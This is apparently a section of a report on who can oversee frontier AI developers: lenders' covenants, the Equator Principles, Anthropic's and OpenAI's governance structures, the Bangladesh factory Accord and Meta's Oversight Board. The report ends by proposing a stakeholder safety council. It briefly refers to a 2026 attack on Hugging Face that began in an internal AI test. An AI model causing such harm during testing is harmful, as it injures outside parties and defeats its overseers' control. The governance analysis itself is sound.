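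A contract could instead set a price for pausing. Meta's deal for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana has a similar term. Meta can leave its lease every four years, but it must make up the difference if the investors cannot recover an agreed amount by selling the building, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. An AI developer could negotiate a right to suspend part of its rent during a safety pause, with a government or an insurer covering the lender's loss. In the example, $11 million would be enough to remove the lender's reason to resist the pause, but it would not give the lender a reason to look for the danger.

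### What creditors achieve after a breach

Lenders can change what companies do. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) studied the filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, between 10 and 20 per cent of the companies reported breaking a financial covenant. Most of those that did were still making their payments, so their lenders were acting well before bankruptcy.

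After a breach, companies made fewer acquisitions, invested less, reduced their debts, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often. Many of these changes coincided with amended loan contracts that restricted managers more tightly, but the chief executives' departures suggested that lenders also had informal influence. The companies' profits and share prices then tended to improve.

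*Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (2009), an earlier study by the same three economists, found that 32 per cent of a large sample of bank loans to public companies explicitly limited the borrower's capital spending. A limit on spending for new computing would therefore be familiar to banks, and it would slow a frontier developer more directly than most safety rules do.

These studies are good evidence that lenders have power, but the lenders used it to get their money back. A company that spends less and pays down debt is safer for its bank, and in these studies it was often better for shareholders too. After a safety breach, the bank's interest could conflict with safety. A developer short of cash can improve its accounts by releasing a model early, and a lender worried about repayment might encourage it. Many of the companies in the studies also depended on their banks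 more than Anthropic does.

### The Equator Principles

Banks have previously attached conditions to loans for the benefit of outsiders. Ten banks adopted the Equator Principles in 2003, and more than 100 financial institutions have since joined. Under the principles, lenders check the environmental and social effects of large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. The principles cover project finance for projects that cost at least $10 million, as well as some other loans. In project finance, lenders rely mainly on one project's income for repayment.

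The bank first places the project in one of three risk categories. For riskier projects, the borrower must assess the likely harm, consult the people affected, set up a way for them to complain and write a plan to manage the damage. For the riskiest, an independent consultant reviews this work. The bank then makes following the plan a covenant of the loan, and the borrower reports on it regularly. If the borrower breaks the covenant, the bank tries to agree on a remedy but keeps the right to declare a default.

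This answers much of the objection from the loan example. A bank that demanded costly safeguards alone might lose the customer to a rival, but the rival cannot undercut it if both have promised to demand the same safeguards. The banks borrowed their standards from the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, so they did not need to be experts on dams.

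The evidence on whether the principles improve projects is much weaker. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that banks that had adopted the principles were larger and had better social and environmental policies than other banks. It concluded that banks used adoption mainly to signal responsible conduct. But the study compared banks, not the dams and mines they financed, and more responsible banks may have been more willing to join. Banks publish the number of projects they review but often few details about individual ones, so it is hard to tell how many projects the principles have improved or stopped.

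The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States was a hard test of the principles. Seventeen banks, most of which had adopted them, lent $2.5 billion to build it. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that the pipeline threatened its water and sacred sites. Several banks, including the Dutch bank ING, sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but other lenders replaced them and oil began to flow that June. Under the principles at the time, complying with national law was largely sufficient in rich countries with strong legal systems. Banks tightened this rule in 2020, but national law is still the starting point there. The United States, where most of Anthropic's data centres are, has no general federal law on the safety of frontier models for banks to rely on.

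Membership is voluntary, too. Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo all left in 2024, and each has since helped arrange at least one of the loans for Anthropic's computing. The principles also probably would not cover the chip deals, because their definition of a covered corporate loan excludes leasing. Much of the money now comes from investment funds and insurers, so any new agreement would need them to join for it to work.

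### Who would write and enforce a safety covenant

The International Finance Corporation has no standard for frontier models, so the banks could not copy one from it this time. They could use the developer's own safety policy, but unless the contract fixed one version, the developer could weaken the covenant by rewriting the policy. They could also require a procedure and leave the technical judgement to others. For example, Anthropic might promise in its lease to let an approved evaluator test every model trained on the chips, and to release none until the lenders had received the evaluator's report. The banks could check that the report had arrived without knowing how to test a model for hacking ability.

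Such a covenant would still miss a model that Anthropic used only internally, unless it also covered internal use. Anthropic would also need to record which chips it used for each model and let the evaluator check those records.

Lenders' usual remedies are poorly suited to controlling a dangerous model. If Anthropic broke its promise and the lenders declared a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold, perhaps to another developer with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would lose computing power but could still run the dangerous model elsewhere. Lenders could more easily hold back the next payment or charge more interest, but neither would stop an imminent release.

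Large loans also have many lenders. More than 30 banks joined one loan for a project involving OpenAI and Oracle, according to The Wall Street Journal. In such a group, one bank normally handles the paperwork and acts on the majority's instructions, so a few worried lenders could not enforce the covenant alone. The majority could also agree to ignore a breach for a fee.

People the model might harm could do little about that decision, because they are not parties to the contract and the Equator Principles expressly create no rights for anyone outside it. Lenders answer to their own investors, and banks also answer to officials whose main concern is whether the bank will stay solvent. The contract could give a safety regulator or an independent trustee a veto over any waiver. That body would then be the real overseer, using the loan to enforce its decisions.

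## Investors and trustees: who holds the votes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Shareholders, unlike lenders, elect the directors in most American companies, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Investors who thought a developer was taking reckless risks could therefore try to replace the people running it. At Anthropic and OpenAI they cannot do this on their own, because each company lets a body with a duty to the company's mission choose most or all of the directors.

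### Anthropic's five classes of shares

In November 2026, Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). All were Class A shares, the only one of the company's five classes of common stock that it offered, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Each Class A share in Anthropic carries one vote and a claim on profits. Together they have 49.9 per cent of the general vote, which decides most shareholder matters. A single Class F share has the other 50.1 per cent but no claim on profits. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the chief executive Dario Amodei, the president Daniela Amodei and five other founders.

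The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, holds Anthropic's only Class T share, which earns nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. Class N shares, which mostly belong to Anthropic's business partners, earn the same profits as Class A shares but have no general vote. They usually become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Employees other than the founders will get Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes only on a few matters, according to Financial Express.

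Anthropic told investors that this structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The New York Times Company comes fairly close, since a family trust controls the shares that elect about 70 per cent of its directors. But that family owns part of the business, while Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

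### Counting votes and seats

If every Class A share were voted against Anthropic's founders, the founders would still win by 50.1 to 49.9 percent. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic can sell more Class A shares without reducing the founders' percentage of the vote.

The public investors who bought shares in November have far less than 49.9 per cent of the general vote. Anthropic has roughly 13 billion shares outstanding. Amazon holds about 1.92 billion and Google about 1.77 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, and none of those shares carry a general vote. If we exclude them and the Class N shares that other partners bought in November, the new public investors own about 12 per cent of the voting stock. That gives them about 6 per cent of the general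 vote, or slightly more if partners hold other Class N shares. The founders also own up to 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting options, which could add about nine percentage points to their 50.1 per cent.

According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes. If no majority agrees, the founders' votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, so public investors could decide a vote only in that case.

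The board has seven seats, three of which depend on the general vote and four on the trust.

| Group | General vote | Directors it elects | What it can force alone | What it can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in the November sale | About 6% | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| All Class A shareholders | 49.9% | None, while the founders agree | Nothing | Harmful changes to their own rights, where Delaware law gives them a separate vote |
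| Founders (any four of seven) | 50.1% | 3 | The result of a general vote | Mergers and most charter changes |
| Trustees | None | 4 | The replacement of most of the board | Decisions that need the board's approval, if their directors agree with them |

Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger or a charter change before the shareholders vote on it. The three directors elected by the founders need at least one of the trust's four directors to win board approval for a proposal. The trust's directors need the founders' votes to win shareholder approval. The founders and the trust can therefore block each other's proposals, but public investors cannot block proposals from either side.

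An additional approval requirement on one seat weakens the trust's majority of four seats out of seven (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Whoever gives that approval could withhold it, leaving the trustees sure of filling only three seats. The source is a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, but it links its figures to the final prospectus.

A vacancy can also remove the trustees' majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors from each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive normally broke ties. The trustees therefore went about five months without the majority they were entitled to. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter, which may have changed the rule on ties.

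Even with four reliable directors, the trustees have only indirect control over a decision to release a model. According to NDTV Profit, they have no authority over daily management or strategy and cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. To stop a release that the founders wanted, they would have to learn about it, persuade or replace their directors, and wait for those directors to overrule the management. The model could be released before then. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only through the directors.

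The trustees get early warning of a few events. Under the October charter, Anthropic had to notify them before it transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice before every major release or large training run would be more useful to an overseer.

### Who chooses the trustees and who can overrule them

Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees now elect their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. If the trustees also choose directors by majority vote, three people can replace most of the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

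The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei sits on this committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle board nominations, but it exempts companies that one party controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's power over the board has therefore allowed a senior manager to join the committee that gets advance notice of new trustees.

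Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined later, has a background in law and international affairs. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like these can probably recognise an evasive chief executive, but to judge whether a hacking test was good enough, they will need advice from people who do not work for that executive.

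Anthropic's trust could at first elect one of five directors and was due to gain the right to elect three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026.

Shareholders can also take away the trustees' powers. In 2023, Anthropic said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. The October charter had no such provision, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees are easier to overrule when they disagree with the people building the models than when they disagree with public investors.

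The trust will become the strongest group once most founders have left and the Class F share has ended. The board will then divide into three classes of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of directors, even if the trust had lost its powers.

The trustees answer mainly to one another. The trust exists for a purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected that purpose. The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, go to court to enforce it. But the trust is supposed to restrain these same parties, so they have little reason to complain if the trustees do nothing.

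Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds a second ground for a lawsuit. Its directors must balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce this duty if they own at least 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth of shares. The November sale therefore made such a lawsuit possible for a pension fund, or for a campaign group with about 22,500 shares. It would still be hard to win, because courts usually accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. People who own no shares cannot sue on this ground, even if the company's conduct has harmed them.

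### Suppliers with shares

Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. All received Class N shares. Amazon did not take part but was already a large shareholder.

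| Company | What it supplies | How it finances Anthropic | Does it sell Claude? | Stake after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud computing and chips | Earlier investments, some through notes that became shares | Yes | 14.6% |
| Google | Cloud computing and chips | $10 billion in November, with up to $10 billion more available; guarantees some rent | Yes | 13.4% |
| Broadcom | Computing equipment | $1 billion in November; offers credit for rent and supports chip loans | Not known to | About 0.1% from the November purchase |

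None of these companies can vote its shares on general matters, but each has contracts that matter to Anthropic. Google's remaining $10 billion is subject to conditions, and AMD's further payments depend on deliveries of its chips. Zinner notes that holding such rights does not prove that a supplier has ever used them to pressure Anthropic. The share purchase also reduced these rights, because Google and AMD turned $12.5 billion of conditional finance into cash that they can no longer withhold.

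Broadcom is the clearest case of mixed interests. It sells equipment for Anthropic's use, can lend Anthropic money to pay the rent on that equipment, and now owns shares in Anthropic. Its $1 billion stake is much smaller than the $29 billion it might have to pay if Anthropic defaulted under the June chip deal. A pause in training would worry Broadcom more as a supplier and guarantor than as a shareholder.

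Amazon and Google have more complicated interests, since a pause would cost them money as investors and suppliers but could help them as competitors. It is hard to predict which effect would matter more to them, and an overseer should be more predictable.

### OpenAI's Foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rises enough over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI has raised more money since, so these percentages are probably lower now.

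The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove any of them, whatever the size of its stake. Formally, this is stronger than the Anthropic trust's control of four seats. But when the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, also sat on the company's board. If these directors had approved a risky release at the company, they would have had to reverse their own decision for the Foundation to stop it.

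Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release, even if the release is within the company's own risk limits. This is a clearer stop authority than any Anthropic's trustees have. It is less clear that the committee can halt a training run or an internal test. A power over releases alone would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model behind it. There seems to be no public account of the committee bringing about the pause in training that followed.

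The committee owes much of its formal authority to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. They protect charitable assets in their states, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring in court. In return, OpenAI promised that the Foundation would keep control of the board and that the safety committee would keep its power over releases. Kolter would stay off the company's board but could observe its meetings. When directors of OpenAI Group decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to give notice of major changes to its governance.

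The two attorneys general can demand documents and ask a court to enforce these promises. If they believed the Foundation had abandoned its charitable purpose, they could seek stronger orders against it. They can't approve models or easily judge whether a safety test was adequate, and few people in their offices could try. They had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed something from them. They could have similar leverage if OpenAI goes public, which it does not plan to do before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

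The break-ins of 2026 gave both attorneys general a reason to ask whether OpenAI's directors had put safety first, as the company had promised. Neither is publicly known to have taken enforcement action over the break-ins. Anthropic has never been a charity and made no such agreement, so an attorney general worried about its trust would have much less to enforce.

### Should investors have more say?

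Investors are better qualified than trustees in one respect, because they lose money when the company makes mistakes. A scandal or a lawsuit can wipe out years of profit, and shareholders sometimes notice the risk before managers do. Activist shareholders at Meta raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, but the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over the same issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so the activists could warn him but not outvote him. Anthropic's shareholders are in much the same position with its founders.

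Large funds have a broader reason to care, because a fund that owns shares across the whole market loses money if one of the companies it invests in damages the others. Economists call such a fund a universal owner. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, based in Oslo, owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an investment fund in Oslo to answer the same questions about control as a laboratory in California.

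Suppose such a fund owns the same percentage of every listed company, and a safety pause would reduce Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, or $15 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the November sale. The fund gains only if the pause prevents more than $15 billion of expected losses at other companies. Cutting the chance of a $3 trillion disaster by half a percentage point would only offset the loss. The pause in the earlier loan example prevented $250 million of expected harm, one-sixtieth of that amount.

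A universal owner therefore has reason to worry about a disaster that would damage whole economies, but little reason to worry about a hospital or a small agency. It also counts only losses that reduce share prices. If a model helped somebody kill a thousand people in a country with no large listed companies, the deaths might barely affect the fund's accounts.

Investors have occasionally used their votes for such broader reasons. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board with the support of large index funds, after arguing that Exxon was unprepared for a move away from fossil fuels. It is unclear whether the new directors made Exxon greener, since the company later bought another big oil producer. Engine No. 1 could win because Exxon's shareholders elected the whole board with one vote per share. The same campaign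 at Anthropic would win no seats unless the founders supported it or could not agree.

Many of Anthropic's public shareholders may own it without having chosen to. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported that the stock was expected to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 quickly. Funds that track an index have to buy the companies in it. These funds compete by charging very low fees, which leaves little money for staff who could question a developer about its tests.

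Investors also have a strong reason to prefer speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that Anthropic's investors are betting on fast progress and will not let the company slow down because they cannot take back what they have already spent. This overstates their power, since they lack the votes to stop a slowdown, but they still have influence. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sales, according to Zinner, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before them. Together, these sums cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026, but not the roughly $900 billion due over a longer period. Unless customers pay for the rest, Anthropic will need to raise more money from investors, who could refuse.

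Anthropic chose this structure to limit investors' influence in the meantime. It warned buyers that its decisions could conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Buyers accepted this, and demand was almost seven times the number of shares on sale. They probably expected the founders to make such decisions only rarely.

### Trustees without a financial stake

A trustee with no shares can support a costly pause without losing money, and so avoids the conflict of interest that makes investors doubtful overseers. The founders still have a conflict. Each was worth over $20 billion after the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, but each would still have at least $4 billion whose value depends on Anthropic's success. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation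 has a charitable budget that depends heavily on OpenAI's share price, so its directors could sincerely believe that a fast release would pay for more good works.

Having nothing to gain also doesn't give a trustee a reason to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that someone who controls a system should have something to lose by failing to stop it. An Anthropic trustee who approves of everything risks embarrassment and perhaps not being reappointed by her colleagues, but one who removes directors to stop a release will face angry founders, employees and investors within hours.

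In November 2023, OpenAI's three outside directors, who owned no shares in the business, joined a fourth director in dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. They gave the public only a vague explanation. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss him, but people with a financial stake in the company made the decision impossible to sustain.

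This suggests that trustees need public support when they use their power, and are unlikely to get it if they have explained nothing beforehand. It does not show that the directors were right or that overruling them was wrong. Anthropic's trustees could publish an annual account of what they asked the company, which documents they saw and how they chose their directors. They could also name in advance the events that would lead them to replace a director. Neither step would require new votes or a new law.

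Publishing reasons would make the trustees easier to criticise, but they would be no easier to replace unless someone outside the trust had a part in choosing them. Giving this role to shareholders would bring back the conflict that the trust was meant to avoid. The people affected by Anthropic's models have no such conflict, and the law requires the directors to consider their interests, but these people cannot vote for the directors or the trustees.

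## Stakeholder bodies: the Bangladesh factory accord and Meta's Oversight Board

People whom a company may harm have occasionally won seats on the body that oversees it. This happened in the garment industry after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing at least 1,138 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract to have the brands' supplier factories inspected and repaired. The first signatories were 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, and 220 brands had joined by July 2015.

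The Accord eventually covered more than 1,600 factories that the brands did not own, most of them far from the brands' headquarters. A frontier developer that works in other companies' data centres presents a similar oversight problem, though with far fewer sites.

### How the Accord worked

A steering committee ran the Accord. The brands and the unions each chose three members. The neutral chair came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes. The committee tried to reach consensus and voted by majority when it could not.

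The committee left inspections to a chief safety inspector, who chose the engineers and could not also work for a brand, union or factory. The committee set the inspector's pay and approved the budget, but it could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless it had clear evidence of incompetence or misconduct. By late 2017, the Accord had more than 100 engineers, who made up to 500 follow-up visits a month, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. That was enough to visit each factory every three or four months.

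After an inspection, the inspector had two weeks to report to the factory's managers, its safety committee, any unions there, the brands and the steering committee. The report and any repair plan had to be public within six weeks. Workers could report dangers confidentially and could refuse to enter a building if they had good reason to think it unsafe.

The factory owners had not signed the contract, so the unions could not enforce it against them. The unions relied instead on the brands, which had promised to make their suppliers finish repairs by fixed deadlines, and to warn, and eventually drop, any supplier that refused. The brands also had to agree terms that let the factories afford the repairs, and to maintain their orders from their main suppliers for two years where this was commercially viable. Without these duties, a brand could have abandoned the unsafe factories and left their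 workers unemployed.

The brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much clothing each made in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year per brand. A union that thought a brand had broken its promises could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the result.

### What the inspections achieved

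According to headlines collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, early inspections found about 80,000 hazards in 1,106 factories, or about 72 per factory. By the end of June 2026, inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards at the 1,773 factories then in the programme and had verified repairs for 81 per cent of the hazards, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Factories said that roughly 11,000 of the nearly 30,000 remaining hazards were ready for inspection. TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) gives a much higher total of almost 294,000 hazards, perhaps because it includes factories that have since left.

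Repairs seem to have slowed after the first few years. By late 2017, factories had reported fixing, or inspectors had verified as fixed, 81 per cent of the hazards found in initial inspections, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. The closest figure for June 2026 is 87 per cent. The comparison is rough because both the group of factories and the method of calculation have changed. But after an explosion and fire at a factory in Ashulia in September 2026, the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* acknowledged that hundreds of factories had not finished their repairs.

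The programme has controlled the worst dangers more effectively. Inspectors found critical defects in 641 boilers, and by June 2026 they had verified repairs to 51 per cent of these. Another 36 per cent were out of use until their owners repaired them, and 13 per cent were permanently shut down. On these figures, no boiler was still running with a known critical defect. Inspectors had verified only 13 per cent of all boiler repairs, though factories claimed that 73 per cent were ready. The original programme did not cover boilers, and in 2017 one exploded at a factory that the Accord had inspected for other hazards, killing more than ten people.

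These figures come mostly from the programme itself, and there is less independent evidence. The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial at 84 factories in a rival programme set up by North American brands. When the brands enforced a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers, factories complied better and the committees had small positive effects, with no sign that workers lost jobs or pay. The trial supports the idea that buyers can enforce safety rules abroad, but it did not test the Accord's union seats or its arbitration.

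### Two brands go to arbitration

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations, accused two brands of failing to make their suppliers finish repairs on time and to agree terms that would let the suppliers pay for the work. The steering committee investigated both complaints but could not agree on either. In one case, all three union members found merit in the complaint and all three brand members found none, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). The ILO's representative could have broken the tie but repeatedly declined to vote, according to Desierto's *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* (2017).

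The brands then argued that the unions could not go to arbitration, because the committee had reached no majority decision for them to appeal. The tribunal disagreed. On the brands' reading, a union member of the committee would have had to vote against the union's own complaint to produce a decision the union could appeal.

Both brands settled before the main hearing, 15 and 17 months after the unions started the cases. One brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018 without deciding whether either brand had broken the Accord, and it kept their names confidential, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's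 *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

Some of the delay came from the contract, which did not address key issues. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) lists this among the procedural hurdles. The parties had to agree on the arbitration rules and the legal seat after the dispute had begun. A union can still use a ruling on fire doors after 15 months, but an AI developer could release several models in that time.

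### Bangladesh takes over the inspections

The Worker Rights Consortium's *Bangladesh Government Attempts to Paralyze Accord and Strip Its Independence* (2021) argued that the Accord was a private contract and would continue to bind the brands. The brands' promises did remain binding, but the engineers still needed an office in Bangladesh and access to the factories.

In June 2017 brands and unions agreed to extend the Accord for three years from May 2018. Bangladesh's High Court suspended the new agreement and asked why an extension without permission from the government, owners and workers should be legal, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Bangladesh high court stays new Accord agreement* (2017). The president of a Bangladeshi garment workers' league had filed the petition, so the unions that had signed the Accord did not represent every workers' organisation.

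A Chittagong factory that felt wronged by the Accord then won a court order barring the government from extending the programme's stay, according to The Daily Star's *Accord's extension runs into trouble*. The government was willing to let the Accord stay only under tight restrictions. Critics cited by Just Style claimed that one of these would have forbidden inspectors to identify new safety violations.

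The court of appeal kept extending the deadline while the two sides negotiated, according to UNI Global Union (2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2019) reports that in May 2019 the court accepted a deal that gave the Accord 281 working days before it handed its work to a national body. During that time, the factory owners' association would have its own unit inside the Accord's office. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Questions raised after agreement reached on Bangladesh Accord* (2019) warned that workers might be less willing to complain with their employers' representatives in the building.

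The national body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions each have six of the 18 seats on its board, so the unions' share has fallen from half (not counting the neutral chair) to a third. But the council's *Memorandum of Association and Articles of Association* requires the board to decide by consensus, so brands and owners cannot outvote the unions, though owners can block anything the unions propose. If the board cannot agree, a neutral convener mediates. The ILO's country director now has that job, according to the council's *Governance*.

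The chief safety officer kept much of the old inspector's independence, but a government panel decides whether to evacuate a dangerous factory. The council also needs official permission for its activities. In return, it gained a sanction that the Accord's contract lacked, because the owners' associations can withhold export paperwork from a factory that refuses repairs.

The brands and unions still have a binding contract, and 300 brands had signed its latest version by September 2026, according to the International Accord. The part that covers Bangladesh lasts until the end of 2026, and both sides were preparing to negotiate a renewal.

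An overseer of Anthropic would depend on governments in a similar way. The company could promise to admit inspectors to its leased data centre in Norway, but Norwegian law would still govern what they could do there. The American government might also bar foreign inspectors from seeing certain files. The Accord had to negotiate with Bangladesh from a weak position, because a court was about to close its office. An AI oversight body would probably get better terms if it approached the host governments before it started work.

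### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The board began taking cases in 2020. Meta chose the first co-chairs, and together they picked the other early members. Later members joined through the board's own selection process. Most of the board's members are lawyers, academics, journalists or former politicians, and users elected none of them.

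Meta pays for the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board depends on Meta to provide more when the money runs low.

The Oversight Board's rulings on whether a particular post should stay online bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its advice on Meta's general rules is not binding, but the company must respond publicly. Users sent the board about 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and it published 12 decisions that year and about 50 the next. The board can therefore help very few users directly, and most of its influence comes from its advice.

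The board reports that Meta has adopted or made progress on about three quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. But in that tally, a clearer notice to users counts as much as a change that loses Meta money or political support. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also advised the company to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

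In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the Oversight Board criticised the company for making the changes hastily. An AI board with the same powers could order a developer to correct one harmful answer but could only comment on the release of the model that produced it.

The board also relies on Meta for information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked how the company treated prominent users. After leaked documents revealed a special review system for those users, the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about it. The Accord's engineers could inspect fire exits themselves, so they depended less on what the factories told them.

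### Proposals for AI developers

Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI has not created one. In 2023 it paid for ten experiments in public input, at $100,000 each. That year Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained one on the results. The participants could influence how the model behaved, but they had no right to inspect the company or delay a release.

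Google's 2019 outside council failed over its membership. Google chose the members itself, employees protested against one of them, and the company abolished the council nine days after announcing it. In their 2023 guide to designing AI ethics boards, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discuss who should sit on one and whether its decisions should bind the company. No frontier developer is known to have let its staff, customers and the public vote on whether to release a model.

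### A council for one developer

A council for Anthropic could have twelve voting members and a neutral chair.

| Group | Seats | Who would choose the members | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, including contractors | 2 | Staff, by secret ballot | Shares and jobs |
| Business customers | 2 | Customers, with one vote each; investors and suppliers could not vote | They want better models soon |
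| Communities near data centres | 2 | Elected local councils | Tax revenue and local jobs |
| The American public | 3 | A panel of 100 residents drawn by lot | Few have a direct stake |
| People abroad | 3 | A panel of 100 people drawn by lot from several host countries | Some may favour a local competitor |

Staff and customers, who have the most to gain from a quick release, would have only four of the twelve votes. Anthropic could speak at meetings but not vote. It might refuse to accept these terms, since the brands had half the seats under the Accord. People abroad would still have too few seats relative to their share of consumer use of Claude, most of which is outside the United States.

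The lottery selects panels of 100 because a very small sample could easily leave out a large group. If the lottery chose the three members directly, a group that made up a quarter of the population would have a 42 per cent chance of getting no seat. A panel of 100 would almost certainly include people from that group. If the panel then elected three people by proportional voting, any 26 panel members who agreed on a candidate could guarantee that candidate a seat.

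The council would hire a chief safety officer on the Accord's terms, with engineers who could see test results and internal records. On the officer's advice, the council could delay a release, restrict the company's own use of a model, or stop a test after an incident until the company had fixed the cause. The council needs power over internal use and testing because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

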